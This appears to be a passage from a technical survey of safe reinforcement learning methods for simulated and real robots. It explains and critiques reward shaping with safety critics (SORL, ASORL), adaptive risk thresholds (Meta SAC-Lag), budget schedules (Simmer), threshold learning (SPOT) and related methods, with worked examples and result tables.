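The agent receives a fixed penalty only after something has gone wrong. A safety critic estimates the danger some steps earlier, but SQRL and Recovery RL use this estimate to reject actions, which requires a risk threshold. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) introduces SORL, which uses the estimate to change the reward instead. The agent may take any action, but the more dangerous the critic rates a step, the less reward the agent earns for it. Honari et al. claim that the designer no longer has to tune how far to restrict the policy search space, because the algorithm reaches "a natural trade-off" between performance and safety.

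### Two objectives and one reward

SORL starts from two objectives, the return $J_r(\pi)$ and the expected accumulated cost $J_c(\pi)$. Honari and colleagues look for a shaped reward $\hat r$ that orders policies as Pareto dominance does:

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi)\ge J_{\hat r}(\pi')\;\Rightarrow\; J_r(\pi)\ge J_r(\pi')\;\text{ and }\;J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi')$$

In general, no reward can achieve this. Of any two policies, one has a shaped return at least as high as the other's, so this rule would require that policy to be at least as good on both objectives. But neither the parcel robot's fast gait nor its medium gait dominates the other. A shaped reward has to favour one of the two gaits, which sets a rate of exchange between return and cost.

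The cost signal itself is zero at almost every step, so it says little about the danger of the present action. SORL therefore uses the safety critic:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\begin{cases}\big(1-\lambda\, Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a) & \text{if } r(s,a)\ge 0\\[2pt] \lambda\, Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\,r(s,a) & \text{if } r(s,a)<0\end{cases}$$

The shaping factor $\lambda>0$ sets how strongly the critic changes the reward. If the step leads to an unsafe state, the agent instead receives the terminal penalty $-C$, where $C$ is set using the bound of Thomas and colleagues. With $\lambda=1$, rewards of 2 and −2 change as follows.

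| Original reward | Critic value 0 | Critic value 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.6 |

Honari combines the two cases into one formula in his thesis:

$$\tilde r=\max(r,0)-\lambda\,Q_{\text{safe}}\,|r|$$

The first term raises every negative reward to zero, and the second subtracts a penalty for risk. In the table, the penalty at a critic value of 0.3 is 0.6 for both rewards.

The deduction for a given risk is therefore proportional to the reward at that step. If a designer doubles every reward, the deductions double too, so $\lambda$ can stay the same, unlike a fixed penalty weight $w$. But when the reward for a step is zero, there is no deduction, however dangerous the step is. If the parcel robot earned a reward only on delivery, the critic would hardly affect its rewards before the last step.

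Errors in the critic also matter less in SORL than in a filter. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would allow an action with a critic value of 0.19 and block one with a value of 0.21, while SORL with $\lambda=1$ would reduce a reward of 2 to 1.62 for the first and 1.58 for the second. Because SORL blocks nothing, the agent can still collect the data that would correct an overestimate.

### The training loop

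SORL can run on top of any standard algorithm that learns without a model of the environment. Honari and colleagues use soft actor-critic. At each step, two safety critics estimate the risk of the agent's action, and SORL takes the higher estimate. It then updates the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, recomputes $C$ from them, and adjusts $\lambda$ to match the aggressiveness parameter $\Delta$, which the designer chooses. Finally, it computes the shaped reward and stores the transition for training.

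Like D-ATACOM, SORL stores violations in a second memory, and its safety critics train on both memories. The policy and its value function train on the shaped rewards.

The stored reward reflects the critic and $\lambda$ as they were at the time of the step. If an untrained critic overestimates the risk, the deduction stays in the memory after the critic has improved. The memory in Honari's experiments holds a million transitions, so old deductions can influence training for a long time.

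### The safety condition

Honari and colleagues prove a condition on $\lambda$ under which every safe action has a higher optimal value than every unsafe one. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid failure afterwards. They make three assumptions:

- Once failure is unavoidable, it happens within $H^*$ steps.
- Rewards lie between a negative number $r_{\min}$ and a positive number $r_{\max}$.
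- Each state is either certainly unsafe or certainly not.

The third assumption is weaker than the one the proof uses, which is that an agent in a safe state can stay safe forever. That isn't true of a robot that can slip by chance.

As in the bound of Thomas and colleagues, the proof compares the best case for a doomed agent with the worst case for a safe one, but it also counts the critic's deductions. Failure is at most $H^*-t$ steps away at step $t$, so the critic's value is at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^{H^*-t}$, which guarantees a minimum deduction. If the accident comes after $x$ steps, the doomed agent's return is therefore at most

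$$R(x)=\sum_{t=0}^{x-1}\gamma^t\big(1-\lambda\gamma_{\text{safe}}^{H^*-t}\big)r_{\max}-\frac{\gamma^x C}{1-\gamma}$$

The safe agent earns $r_{\min}$ at every step, with the critic at the highest value it can have in a safe state, $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. The difference between the two returns is the aggressiveness parameter:

$$\Delta=\frac{\lambda\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}-\max_{1\le x\le H^*}R(x)$$

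The guarantee holds if $\Delta>0$.

### Where the guarantee comes from

Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, with $\gamma=0.99$, $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=0.6$, $H^*=10$ and $C$ at its lower bound of 1.21. For values of $\lambda$ in the range that matters here, the doomed agent does best if the accident comes as late as possible, after 10 steps. It then earns 9.6 in rewards, pays 109.6 after the accident and loses another $1.38\lambda$ through the critic, so its return is at most $-100-1.38\lambda$. The safe agent's return is at least $-60\lambda$. The margin is

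$$\Delta\approx 100-58.6\,\lambda$$

and it is positive if $\lambda$ is below about 1.7.

The condition limits $\lambda$ only from above. It holds even at $\lambda=0$, where the critic doesn't affect the reward, and the margin is largest there. The guarantee therefore comes from the terminal penalty $C$. The critic's deductions weaken it, because they can lower the worst safe return by $60\lambda$ but may lower the best unsafe return by only $1.38\lambda$. In practice a safe agent rarely has a critic value of 0.6 at every step, so a $\lambda$ above 1.7 isn't necessarily unsafe.

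The guarantee also requires the agent to lose $C$ at every step after a violation, which is equivalent to a single deduction of about 121. In the experiments an episode ends at the first violation, and the pseudocode records a single reward of $-C$. Unless the value function treats the failure state as giving a reward of $-C$ at every later step, the total deduction is only 1.21. The bound on the doomed agent's return would then be about $8.5-1.38\lambda$, and no positive $\lambda$ would meet the condition.

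The theorem does not cover the parcel robot, which can fall by chance, but the example shows how little the shaping may change returns when the risk is spread over many steps. Suppose that the robot is equally likely to fall at each of 50 steps and that all its rewards are positive. With the fast gait, the chance of a fall is 0.7 per cent at each step, and the critic's value is about 0.01. At $\lambda=1$ the shaping lowers the fast gait's return from 10 to 9.9, while the medium gait's return stays just below 8. The choice of gait then depends on $C$. The slow gait is best if the penalty for a fall is 121, and the fast gait is best if it is 1.21.

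### Seven robot tasks

Honari and colleagues tested SORL on seven simulated tasks. In four, a cheetah, an ant, a hopper or a two-legged walker had to run forward without falling or exceeding a speed limit. In two others, an ant or a drone had to move in a circle without leaving a safe region narrower than the circle. The last was the task in which a robot hand turns an egg. Like Thomas and colleagues, they removed the bonus for staying upright.

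They compared SORL with six methods: a plain Lagrangian method, SQRL, Recovery RL, RCPO (which subtracts cost times a learned multiplier from the reward), RSPO (which gradually reduces the Lagrangian term to zero), and soft actor-critic with the terminal penalty alone.

SORL had the highest return and the lowest failure rate in the cheetah and hopper tasks. In the walker and drone tasks, it had the highest return and a failure rate close to the lowest. It was the safest method in the running ant, circling ant and egg tasks, but its return was only comparable to the others'.

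The paper plots its results as curves without a table of final values and doesn't give the number of random seeds, so the size of SORL's lead is hard to judge. Return also depends on safety in this test, because an agent that fails early ends its episode and can't earn any more reward.

The researchers disabled pre-training for all methods, which gave every agent the same start but removed a central part of SQRL and Recovery RL. The comparison therefore shows that SORL works well without pre-training, but not that it would beat these methods when a designer has recorded accidents or a harmless practice environment to pre-train them with.

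The comparison with the terminal penalty alone comes closest to isolating the effect of the shaping. But SORL differs from that method both by deducting rewards for risk and by removing negative rewards. Testing a version with only one of these changes would show which helps.

### The claim of a natural trade-off

Honari and colleagues set $\Delta$ separately for each task, at values from about 0 to about 500, and tuned the competing methods for each task too. The experiments therefore compare tuned methods and do not show that SORL finds a good trade-off without tuning. Honari states in the thesis that the choice of $\lambda$ determines where the policy ends up on the Pareto front.

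In the thesis he gives a better reason for preferring $\Delta$ to a cost limit. With a cost limit, the designer chooses how tightly to constrain the policy and the trade-off follows from the optimisation, while $\Delta$ specifies the trade-off directly. This helps a designer who has no particular limit in mind. But a hospital that can accept one critical failure in a hundred treatments cannot convert this requirement into a value of $\Delta$, because $\Delta$ is a difference between two worst-case returns.

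The scale of $\Delta$ also depends on the rewards. For rewards between $-R$ and $R$, the formula becomes $\Delta\approx R\,(100-58.6\lambda)$. With $\Delta=50$, $\lambda$ is 0.85 when $R=1$ and 1.28 when $R=2$. A designer who sets $\lambda$ directly can therefore keep it when the rewards double, but one who sets it through a fixed $\Delta$ cannot.

Honari and colleagues saw significant changes in performance when $\Delta$ changed by about 50. If rewards are between −1 and 1, this is a change of 0.85 in $\lambda$, half the range that the condition allows, so we would expect performance to change. If rewards are between −5 and 5, it is a change of only 0.17, which would mean the results are much more sensitive to $\lambda$.

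The name "aggressiveness parameter" can mislead too. According to the paper, SORL gives more priority to performance as $\Delta$ approaches zero. But for a given range of rewards, $\Delta$ falls as $\lambda$ rises, and a larger $\lambda$ means a larger deduction for every risky step. Lowering $\Delta$ to make a robot bolder might therefore make it more careful. The larger deductions give the robot more reason to avoid danger if it can easily do so. If it has to work close to danger, they also reduce its reward for behaving safely, which makes an early failure less bad by comparison.

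This might explain why, in tests with several values of $\Delta$, the walker reached higher returns with fewer violations when $\Delta$ was low, while the running ant needed a higher $\Delta$. The tests included −100 and −50, where the guarantee doesn't hold. Honari and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the two robots have different dynamics and constraints. A designer with a new robot doesn't know in advance whether to raise or lower $\Delta$.

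### What happens to negative rewards

Where the critic's value is zero, SORL turns every negative reward into zero, so the agent receives the same reward for a small loss as for a large one. In a coffee-pouring task that Honari used to test another method, a robot arm receives a reward of −2 times its distance from the target until it is within 5 centimetres. Under SORL's shaping, an arm that moved safely would receive zero at every distance beyond that, so the reward would not guide it towards the target.

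The shaping can also reverse the ranking of two perfectly safe policies. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step and another alternates between 3 and −2, averaging 0.5. The first is better, but after shaping the second alternates between 3 and 0, averaging 1.5, so the agent prefers it.

If we add 2 to every original reward, the first policy earns 3 at every step and the second alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5, so the agent prefers the first again. So with SORL, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best even when there is no danger, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it can't as long as all episodes have the same length.

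Adding a constant to avoid negative rewards also makes the agent more averse to risk. At a critic value of 0.3 and $\lambda=1$, the deduction from a reward of 2 is 0.6, but it rises to 3.6 if the designer adds 10 to every reward. The difference between a reward of 2 and one of 3 stays about the same, so risk matters much more to the agent's choices. The designer's choice of zero point for the reward is therefore another safety setting.

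### Adjusting the shaping factor during training

Honari's thesis also presents an adaptive version, ASORL, which changes $\lambda$ as the agent learns. It uses a meta-gradient, a derivative that measures how a setting of the learning algorithm affects the policy after its next update. First the algorithm updates the policy to increase the shaped return at the current $\lambda$. It then works out how a slightly different $\lambda$ would have changed this update, and moves $\lambda$ in the direction that gives the updated policy more of the original reward:

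$$\max_{\lambda>0}\;J_r(\pi_{\theta'})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta(\lambda)>0$$

Here $\pi_{\theta'}$ is the policy after the update. The value network takes $\lambda$ as an input, so the algorithm can compute the derivative. If a new $\lambda$ would violate the condition, the algorithm keeps the old one. Honari first tried to enforce the condition with a Lagrange multiplier, but the results depended heavily on the multiplier's value.

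ASORL accepts any positive $\Delta$, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. But the only measure of safety in the quantity it maximises is the penalty $-C$ for an accident. The condition only limits $\lambda$ from above, so the algorithm can shrink $\lambda$ until the critic has almost no influence, in which case the penalty $C$ would set the trade-off.

ASORL was on the Pareto front in the four running tasks. In the other three, with the circling ant, the drone and the egg, another method did better on both measures. Honari attributes this to the many samples needed to adjust $\lambda$. That may not be the whole explanation, because in the circling-ant task $\Delta$ came fairly close to the value he had found by hand. The large fluctuations in $\lambda$ during training may also have hurt performance, and Honari suspects that the network that has to predict values for a changing $\lambda$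 is part of the problem.

The designer still has to choose a safety discount, $H^*$, a starting value and learning rate for $\lambda$, and a cap on the size of its gradient. Honari used a safety discount of 0.5 for the cheetah and 0.6 for the other robots, and kept the remaining settings the same across all seven tasks. This reduced the tuning needed from one task to the next, although results were worse on three of them.

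### Rewards that vanish at the cost limit

Some later methods also let a learned cost estimate change the reward, but keep a cost limit. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply the reward by a weight that depends on the expected total cost of the episode. This total, $z$, is the cost so far plus the critic's estimate of the discounted cost still to come. The weight is

$$f(z)=\frac{b^d}{b^d-1}\big(1-b^{\,z-d}\big)$$

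where $d$ is the cost limit and $b>1$ sets how sharply the weight drops. With their settings, $d=25$ and $b=3$, the weight stays close to 1 until the total nearly reaches the limit.

| Expected total cost | 20 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the reward | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 | −2 | −8 |

A reward of 2 becomes −4 at a total of 26, so the agent has a strong reason to stop incurring costs. However, the design assumes positive rewards. In a task that also gives negative ones, for instance for moving away from the goal, an agent over its limit could gain reward by doing what is normally penalized, because a reward of −2 becomes +4.

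The total also adds undiscounted past costs to discounted future costs, which are on a different scale. Suppose a robot collides in 5 per cent of its steps, or 50 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, the critic's estimate at the start is about 5, below the limit of 25. The total reaches 25 around step 400, after 20 collisions. Until shortly before then, the shaping has almost no effect, so the method resembles the penalties that start when a budget runs out.

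A strict limit early in training can stop the agent from learning the task, as Günster and colleagues found with their filter. Zhang and Guo therefore use a schedule:

$$d'=\Big(\eta-(\eta-1)\,\frac{\min(e,\,e_{\max})}{e_{\max}}\Big)\,d$$

Here $e$ counts training epochs of 30,000 steps. With $\eta=2$ and $e_{\max}=50$, the limit starts at 50, reaches 37.5 halfway through, and stays at 25 after 1.5 million steps. Using the final limit from the start made the reward on the harder of two navigation tasks much lower and more variable between runs. On the easier task, the reward was lower mainly early in training. The schedule therefore permits more violations early on to get a better policy.

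On six Safety Gym tasks, with three runs each, the method kept its cost very close to the limit of 25 and earned more reward than Lagrangian PPO, which also roughly met it. The designer has to choose $d$, as in any CMDP, and also $b$, $\eta$ and $e_{\max}$. Zhang and Guo tried three values of $b$ and found that larger ones enforced the limit better but gave slightly less reward.

### A score for relative safety

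Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, leave the reward as it is and add a safety score to the value of each action:

$$Q_{\text{aug}}(s,a)=Q_R(s,a)+\alpha\,Q_{\text{score}}(s,a)$$

$Q_R$ is the expected return after the action, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the designer chooses. The score compares the expected cost of similar actions with the average expected cost in that state, $V_C(s)$. For their proofs, Kwon and colleagues approximate it as

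$$Q_{\text{score}}(s,a)\approx-\frac{Q_C(s,a)}{V_C(s)+\epsilon}$$

where $Q_C$ is the expected cost after the action and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

They prove that among policies that never incur a cost, the one with the highest augmented value also has the highest return, whatever the value of $\alpha$. This is because the score is zero for all these policies, so it doesn't distort the choice between them. The agent may still learn a policy that incurs some cost, however, since such a policy may have a higher augmented value if $\alpha$ is small.

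Kwon and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ as the most reward the agent may give up for one unit of the safety score. The resulting penalty per unit of cost varies from state to state. It is about $\alpha/V_C(s)$, so it is 100 times as high in a state with an average expected cost of 0.1 as in one with 10. The agent is therefore more lenient in states where most actions are dangerous than in states that are already fairly safe, which may be the opposite of what a designer wants.

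The score also doesn't measure overall safety. The approximate score, averaged over the policy's own actions, is $-V_C/(V_C+\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, an average expected cost of 10 gives −0.9999 and a cost of 0.1 gives −0.99, so a hundredfold reduction in cost raises the average score by only about 0.01. The score can still steer the agent towards safer actions in each state, but a designer can't translate $\alpha$ into an acceptable number of accidents.

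In the experiments, two kinds of simulated robot performed four tasks while gravity, friction and other physical properties changed between episodes. Kwon and colleagues added the score to RCPO, with a cost limit of zero. They also tested it with a shield, a filter that predicts the next state and rejects actions that might bring the robot too close to an obstacle. Without the shield, the score reduced violations compared with other methods, but adding the shield worked better. Here the score supplements a limit and a filter, and it adds another parameter to set, $\alpha$.

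### Scaling down risky actions

A learned cost estimate can also act on the movement itself. Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, train a second network, the regulator, which multiplies each component of the action by a factor between 0 and 1. The policy learns only from the task reward, while the regulator minimises

$$\beta\,Q_c(s,\rho\odot a)-\kappa\,\log\rho$$

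where $\rho$ is the vector of factors and $\odot$ multiplies it with the action component by component. (The paper writes $\lambda$ for $\kappa$.) The first term favours small, safe movements. The second becomes very large as a factor approaches zero, so the regulator can't simply stop the robot.

Suppose the action has one component and its expected cost is proportional to its size, with a cost of $k$ at full size. The best factor is then $\kappa/(\beta k)$, or 1 if that is smaller. With the values that worked best in the ant tests, $\beta=10$ and $\kappa=0.0015$, an action with an expected cost of 0.001 at full size shrinks to 15 per cent of that size. The two weights affect the best factor only through their ratio, so they set a single trade-off between cost and movement, although their size also affects how fast the regulator learns.

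Dawood and colleagues set the cost budget to zero for their method, so the designer doesn't have to choose a limit. The agent still commits violations, and in a test without added noise it accumulated a cost of 412 over a million training steps. The trade-off depends instead on $\beta$ and $\kappa$, which both needed tuning. A larger $\kappa$ preserved more of the movement but led to more violations.

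On five running tasks with speed limits, the regulator often did much better than earlier methods. With the two-legged walker, the PID Lagrangian method accumulated 126 times as much cost as one version of the regulator. On the same walker, however, the other version had about twice the cost and almost three times the return of a competing method, Safety Editor. On the ant, the version with the lowest cost had a return 41 per cent lower than another competitor's.

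Speed limits also suit this design, because smaller movements usually mean lower speeds. But a robot that has started to tip over may need a large, fast step to stay upright, and scaling that step down could make it fall. Dawood and colleagues plan to extend the method to dangers that don't grow with the size of the action, and to find a way to tune $\beta$ and $\kappa$ automatically.

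## Adjusting the threshold during training, or training for many thresholds

If a designer can't name the right threshold before training, the algorithm can adjust it while the agent learns, or train one policy for many thresholds so that the designer can choose one later. Adjusting the threshold during training requires a rule for whether to raise or lower it. If that rule depends on the agent's return, the threshold may no longer express a safety requirement.

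### A gradient for the risk threshold

Honari's Meta SAC-Lag uses a meta-gradient, as adaptive SORL does, but applies it to a Lagrangian method. The constraint is that the average value of the safety critic must be at most $\varepsilon$, and the algorithm learns $\varepsilon$ along with the policy. At each training step it makes four updates in a fixed order:

1. It updates the multiplier $\nu$, as any Lagrangian method does.
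2. It updates the policy, using the new $\nu$.
3. It draws a new batch of recorded states, works out how a slightly different $\varepsilon$ would have changed the first two updates, and adjusts $\varepsilon$.
4. It adjusts how random the agent's actions are, using the penalised return from the starting states.

The third update moves $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases

$$J_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\big[\nu'\,Q_{\text{safe}}-Q_r\big]$$

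for the updated policy, where $\nu'$ is the new multiplier and $Q_r$ the expected return after an action. This is the opposite of what the policy maximises, because Honari wants $\varepsilon$ to reflect the policy's worst case. Differentiating through the first two updates gives

$$\nabla_\varepsilon J_\varepsilon=3\,\beta_\nu\beta_\theta\;\nabla_\theta Q_{\text{safe}}\cdot\big(\nu'\,\nabla_{\theta'} Q_{\text{safe}}-\nabla_{\theta'} Q_r\big)$$

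where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the policy's parameters before and after its update.

Suppose a slightly faster gait would gain the parcel robot 0.2 of return for each extra 0.01 of risk, a rate of 20. The algorithm lowers $\varepsilon$ if the multiplier is 10, because the extra risk is still worth taking, and raises $\varepsilon$ if the multiplier is 30. If the multiplier is 20, the bracket in the formula is zero and $\varepsilon$ doesn't change.

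But apart from the term for randomness, the bracket is also the gradient that the policy follows, so it is close to zero once the policy has converged, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Training can therefore end at any point on the Pareto front, each with its own multiplier and $\varepsilon$. The final $\varepsilon$ depends on the starting values and the learning rates, and the rule doesn't identify one threshold as the right one.

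Honari started $\varepsilon$ at 1 in every task. The critic's value can't exceed 1, so every policy meets this constraint, and at first the multiplier can only fall. The penalty early in training therefore comes from the multiplier's starting value, which still varied between tasks: 10 for the humanoid and the drawer, 100 for the car and the egg, and 1000 for the box.

The table compares Meta SAC-Lag with the same Lagrangian method using a fixed $\varepsilon$ that Honari tuned for each task. The failure rate is the share of recent episodes that ended in a violation.

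| Task | Return, fixed $\varepsilon$ | Failure rate, fixed $\varepsilon$ | Return, learned $\varepsilon$ | Failure rate, learned $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking below a speed limit | 956.11 | 0.42 | 812.90 | 0.49 |
| Mobile arm closing a drawer | 2.19 | 0.69 | 63.13 | 0.20 |
| Car circling between two walls | 11.65 | 0.10 | 13.79 | 0.31 |
| Arm pushing a box without toppling it | −6.6 | 0.66 | 7.49 | 0.004 |
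| Hand turning an egg | 128.66 | 0.21 | 115.44 | 0.11 |

The learned threshold was far better with the drawer and the box, but with the humanoid it gave a lower return and a higher failure rate. With the car it raised the return by 18 per cent but tripled the failure rate. With the egg it roughly halved the failure rate and lowered the return by 10 per cent.

The learned threshold may not explain the success on the box task. A version of RCPO with a fixed $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, which also adapted the randomness of its actions, reached a return of 7.6 and a failure rate of 0.007 on that task. The drawer task is better evidence that learning the threshold helps, because all three methods with a fixed threshold failed in more than two thirds of their episodes there.

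The results also depend on the formula for $J_\varepsilon$. Honari tried another formula, the product of return and safety, which doesn't contain the multiplier. It did worse on both measures in four tasks and slightly better on both with the car.

He then trained Meta SAC-Lag directly on a real robot arm to carry a full mug of coffee to another cup and pour it. Collisions and spills counted as failures, and the reward did not penalise jerky movement. The results were comparable to those of policies trained in simulation and then transferred to the arm. In the comparison of reward designs, penalising acceleration in the reward raised the success rate, while treating spills as violations made the movements less jerky. All these runs used Meta SAC-Lag, so they show that it can train a real robot without a tuned $\varepsilon$, but not that adjusting $\varepsilon$ during training helped.

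### Schedules for the safety budget

A rule can also change the limit without using the return. Simmer, the method in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), starts training with a strict budget for accumulated cost and loosens it towards a target the designer sets. Unlike Zhang and Guo's schedule, which tightens the limit, Simmer aims to reduce accidents during training.

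Simmer adds the remaining budget $z$ to what the agent observes:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c},\qquad z_0=d$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\gamma_c$ the discount for costs. Without a discount, $z$ is the unused part of the budget. Suppose the budget is 20 and two routes through a hazardous area cross in the middle. One costs 2 before the crossing and 18 after it, and the other costs 18 before and 2 after. Both total 20, so both are safe. But a robot that starts on the second route and switches to the first at the crossing ends with a cost of 36. It can avoid this only if its policy depends on the cost so far.

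Sootla and colleagues noticed that agents with smaller budgets usually had smaller bursts of cost during training, so they raise the budget only as the agent's costs allow. One version uses a PI controller, which is a PID controller without the derivative term. After each block of training it compares a planned budget $d^{\text{ref}}$ with the observed cost and changes the actual budget by

$$u=K_P\,e+K_I\sum e,\qquad e=d^{\text{ref}}-\text{cost}$$

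If the planned budget is 10 and the cost is 14, the error is −4. With $K_P=0.5$, $K_I=0.1$ and no earlier errors, the controller computes a cut of 2.4. If each change is capped at, say, 1, the cut is 1.

The other version uses a small, separate learning algorithm to choose from a fixed list of budgets. When the cost is clearly over the current budget, that algorithm receives a reward of 2 for moving down the list and −1 for staying or moving up. When the cost is clearly under the budget, it receives 2 for moving up, 1 for staying and −1 for moving down. Neither version uses the agent's return on the task to set the budget.

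Sootla and colleagues report that these schedules can reduce violations during training, both when the limit applies to the average cost and when every episode has to meet it. They assume that the agent can do its task at every budget on the list. This is a strong assumption, because the designer may not know which budgets are feasible, including the starting one. The designer also still has to choose the final target, as with D-ATACOM, which adjusts its threshold but keeps a fixed budget for violations.

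### Thresholds that the environment reveals

In some tasks, the agent can learn an unknown threshold. A car that enters a foreign country meets unfamiliar traffic laws, and a new drug has a safe dose that nobody has measured yet. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies agents that receive a noisy sample of the threshold at every step, along with the reward and a safety score. The accumulated safety score must reach the threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter.

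Their algorithm, SPOT, averages the samples from the most recent part of training. With a window setting of 0.5, for example, it uses the latest half of all episodes so far. It then computes how far the average could be from the true threshold:

$$\zeta=\min\left\{H,\;\sqrt{\frac{4H^2\ln(mSAHT/\delta)}{N}}\right\}$$

There are $m$ constraints, $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes. $N$ is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state within the window, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. A cautious designer adds $\zeta$ to the estimate to get a pessimistic threshold, and a bold designer subtracts it. The rest of SPOT is a Lagrangian method that uses the chosen threshold in place of a known one.

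For one constraint, 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is about $91/\sqrt{N}$. The agent has to try an action 82 times before the margin falls below 10, the highest possible score, and about 8,200 times before it falls to 1. The guarantee for pessimistic thresholds assumes that some policy scores comfortably above the raised threshold, which is hard to satisfy while the margin is so wide.

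Zuo and He prove that the total loss of reward and the total violation both grow roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the totals are about ten times as large, so the average per episode falls to about a tenth. Methods that know the threshold in advance have the same order of growth. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and Zuo and He do not address neural-network policies.

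SPOT depends on samples that carry information about the threshold, such as readings from a camera that sometimes misreads speed signs. The environment doesn't supply such samples when people have to decide the threshold, such as how many collisions per year are acceptable. Human labels can provide this information instead, as in the preference-based method of Li, Ruan and Geng.

The designer also chooses how cautious to be, which Zuo and He suggest setting with a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 that blends the pessimistic threshold ($\tau=0$) with the optimistic one ($\tau=1$). Their bounds imply that pessimism reduces both violations and reward. The two thresholds approach each other as data accumulate, so the choice of $\tau$ matters less over time, unlike the choice of a cost limit.

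### When return helps to set the threshold

Unlike Simmer and SPOT, Meta SAC-Lag can use return to set the threshold, so meeting the threshold isn't evidence of safety. If the algorithm loosens a hospital's limit to gain return, the trained policy can satisfy its constraint without meeting the hospital's requirement. In Honari's humanoid task, the robot failed in about half of its episodes with the learned threshold.

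Resilient constrained learning is an approach that answers this objection by charging for every departure from the stated limit. The designer gives a limit $d$ and a price $h(u)$ for exceeding it by $u$. The algorithm solves

$$\max_{\pi,\;u\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d+u$$

Loosening the limit further raises the return at a rate equal to the Lagrange multiplier $\nu$, and raises the penalty for loosening at the rate $h'(u)$. If the algorithm loosens the limit at all, it stops where the two rates are equal, $h'(u)=\nu$.

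On the parcel robot, the multiplier is 50 for limits between 0.02 and 0.10, and 10 for limits between 0.10 and 0.30. For example, the limit could be 0.05, with a penalty of $h(u)=\tfrac{k}{2}u^2$, which is much larger for large departures than for small ones.

| $k$ | Limit after relaxation | Return | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.075 | 6.75 | 0.625 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.25·2 = 0.5 |
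| 100 | 0.15 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

The original limit allowed a return of only 5.5. Relaxation also helps when no policy can meet the limit. With $d=0.01$, an ordinary multiplier grows without bound, but with $k=400$ the algorithm loosens the limit to 0.10 and the multiplier settles at 36.

The relaxed limit still depends on return. But the designer has stated the original limit and the penalty for relaxing it in advance, so anyone can see that the robot's cost is 0.10 when the limit was supposed to be 0.05. Meta SAC-Lag has no original limit to compare with. The designer has to choose $k$, which, like a penalty weight, has to grow with the rewards. This method suits negotiable limits. If the hospital's limit isn't negotiable, the penalty for relaxing it has to be infinite, and the problem becomes an ordinary CMDP again.

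### One policy with an adjustable target

If one policy can serve many limits, the designer can change the limit without retraining. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train such a policy from recorded episodes, so the agent causes no accidents while it learns. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), then searches for the right setting on the running system.

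The policy is a constrained decision transformer (CDT), a neural network that predicts the next action from the episode's history and two targets. The targets are the return the episode should still collect and the cost it may still incur. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the first target and the cost from the second. The network learns by imitation which actions led to which totals in the recorded episodes.

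A CDT can be used by setting its cost target to the limit and its return target to the highest return in the data, but the actual cost often differs from the target. When Wachi and colleagues set the cost target to 20 for a four-legged robot that runs in a circle, its average cost was about 45. On other tasks, the cost was far below the target.

PLS therefore learns how actual results depend on the targets. It uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict a function's value at untried inputs and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The search starts from targets the designer knows are safe. PLS runs 20 episodes with a pair of targets, updates its predictions and chooses the next pair. It considers only pairs whose predicted cost plus a multiple of the prediction's uncertainty is within the limit. At first it picks the most uncertain of the pairs that could enlarge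 the safe set. When little uncertainty is left, it picks pairs with a high predicted return.

For 400 candidate pairs and an accepted failure probability of 5 per cent, the formula gives a large multiple, 5.3 standard deviations, at the tenth evaluation. Wachi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability in this example that no pair PLS tries has an expected cost above the limit. The proof also uses a bound on how fast the cost can change between neighbouring pairs. In the experiments they set this bound to zero, as earlier work had done, and they acknowledge that a few unsafe trials can occur.

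They tested the same trained policies at limits of 20 and 40. Returns are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest in the recorded episodes. The costs below are converted from shares of the limit.

| Task | Return at limit 20 | Cost at limit 20 | Return at limit 40 | Cost at limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 0.78 | 15.4 | 0.70 | 21.6 |
| Ant, circle | 0.41 | 15.4 | 0.55 | 32.8 |
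| Car, circle | 0.72 | 17.6 | 0.80 | 37.2 |
| Drone, running | 0.59 | 10.0 | 0.62 | 36.4 |
| Drone, circle | 0.59 | 18.0 | 0.68 | 38.4 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.98 | 16.4 | 0.99 | 19.6 |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.79 | 0.0 | 0.83 | 0.0 |
| Cheetah, speed limit | 0.99 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 0.83 | 8.4 | 0.84 | 8.0 |

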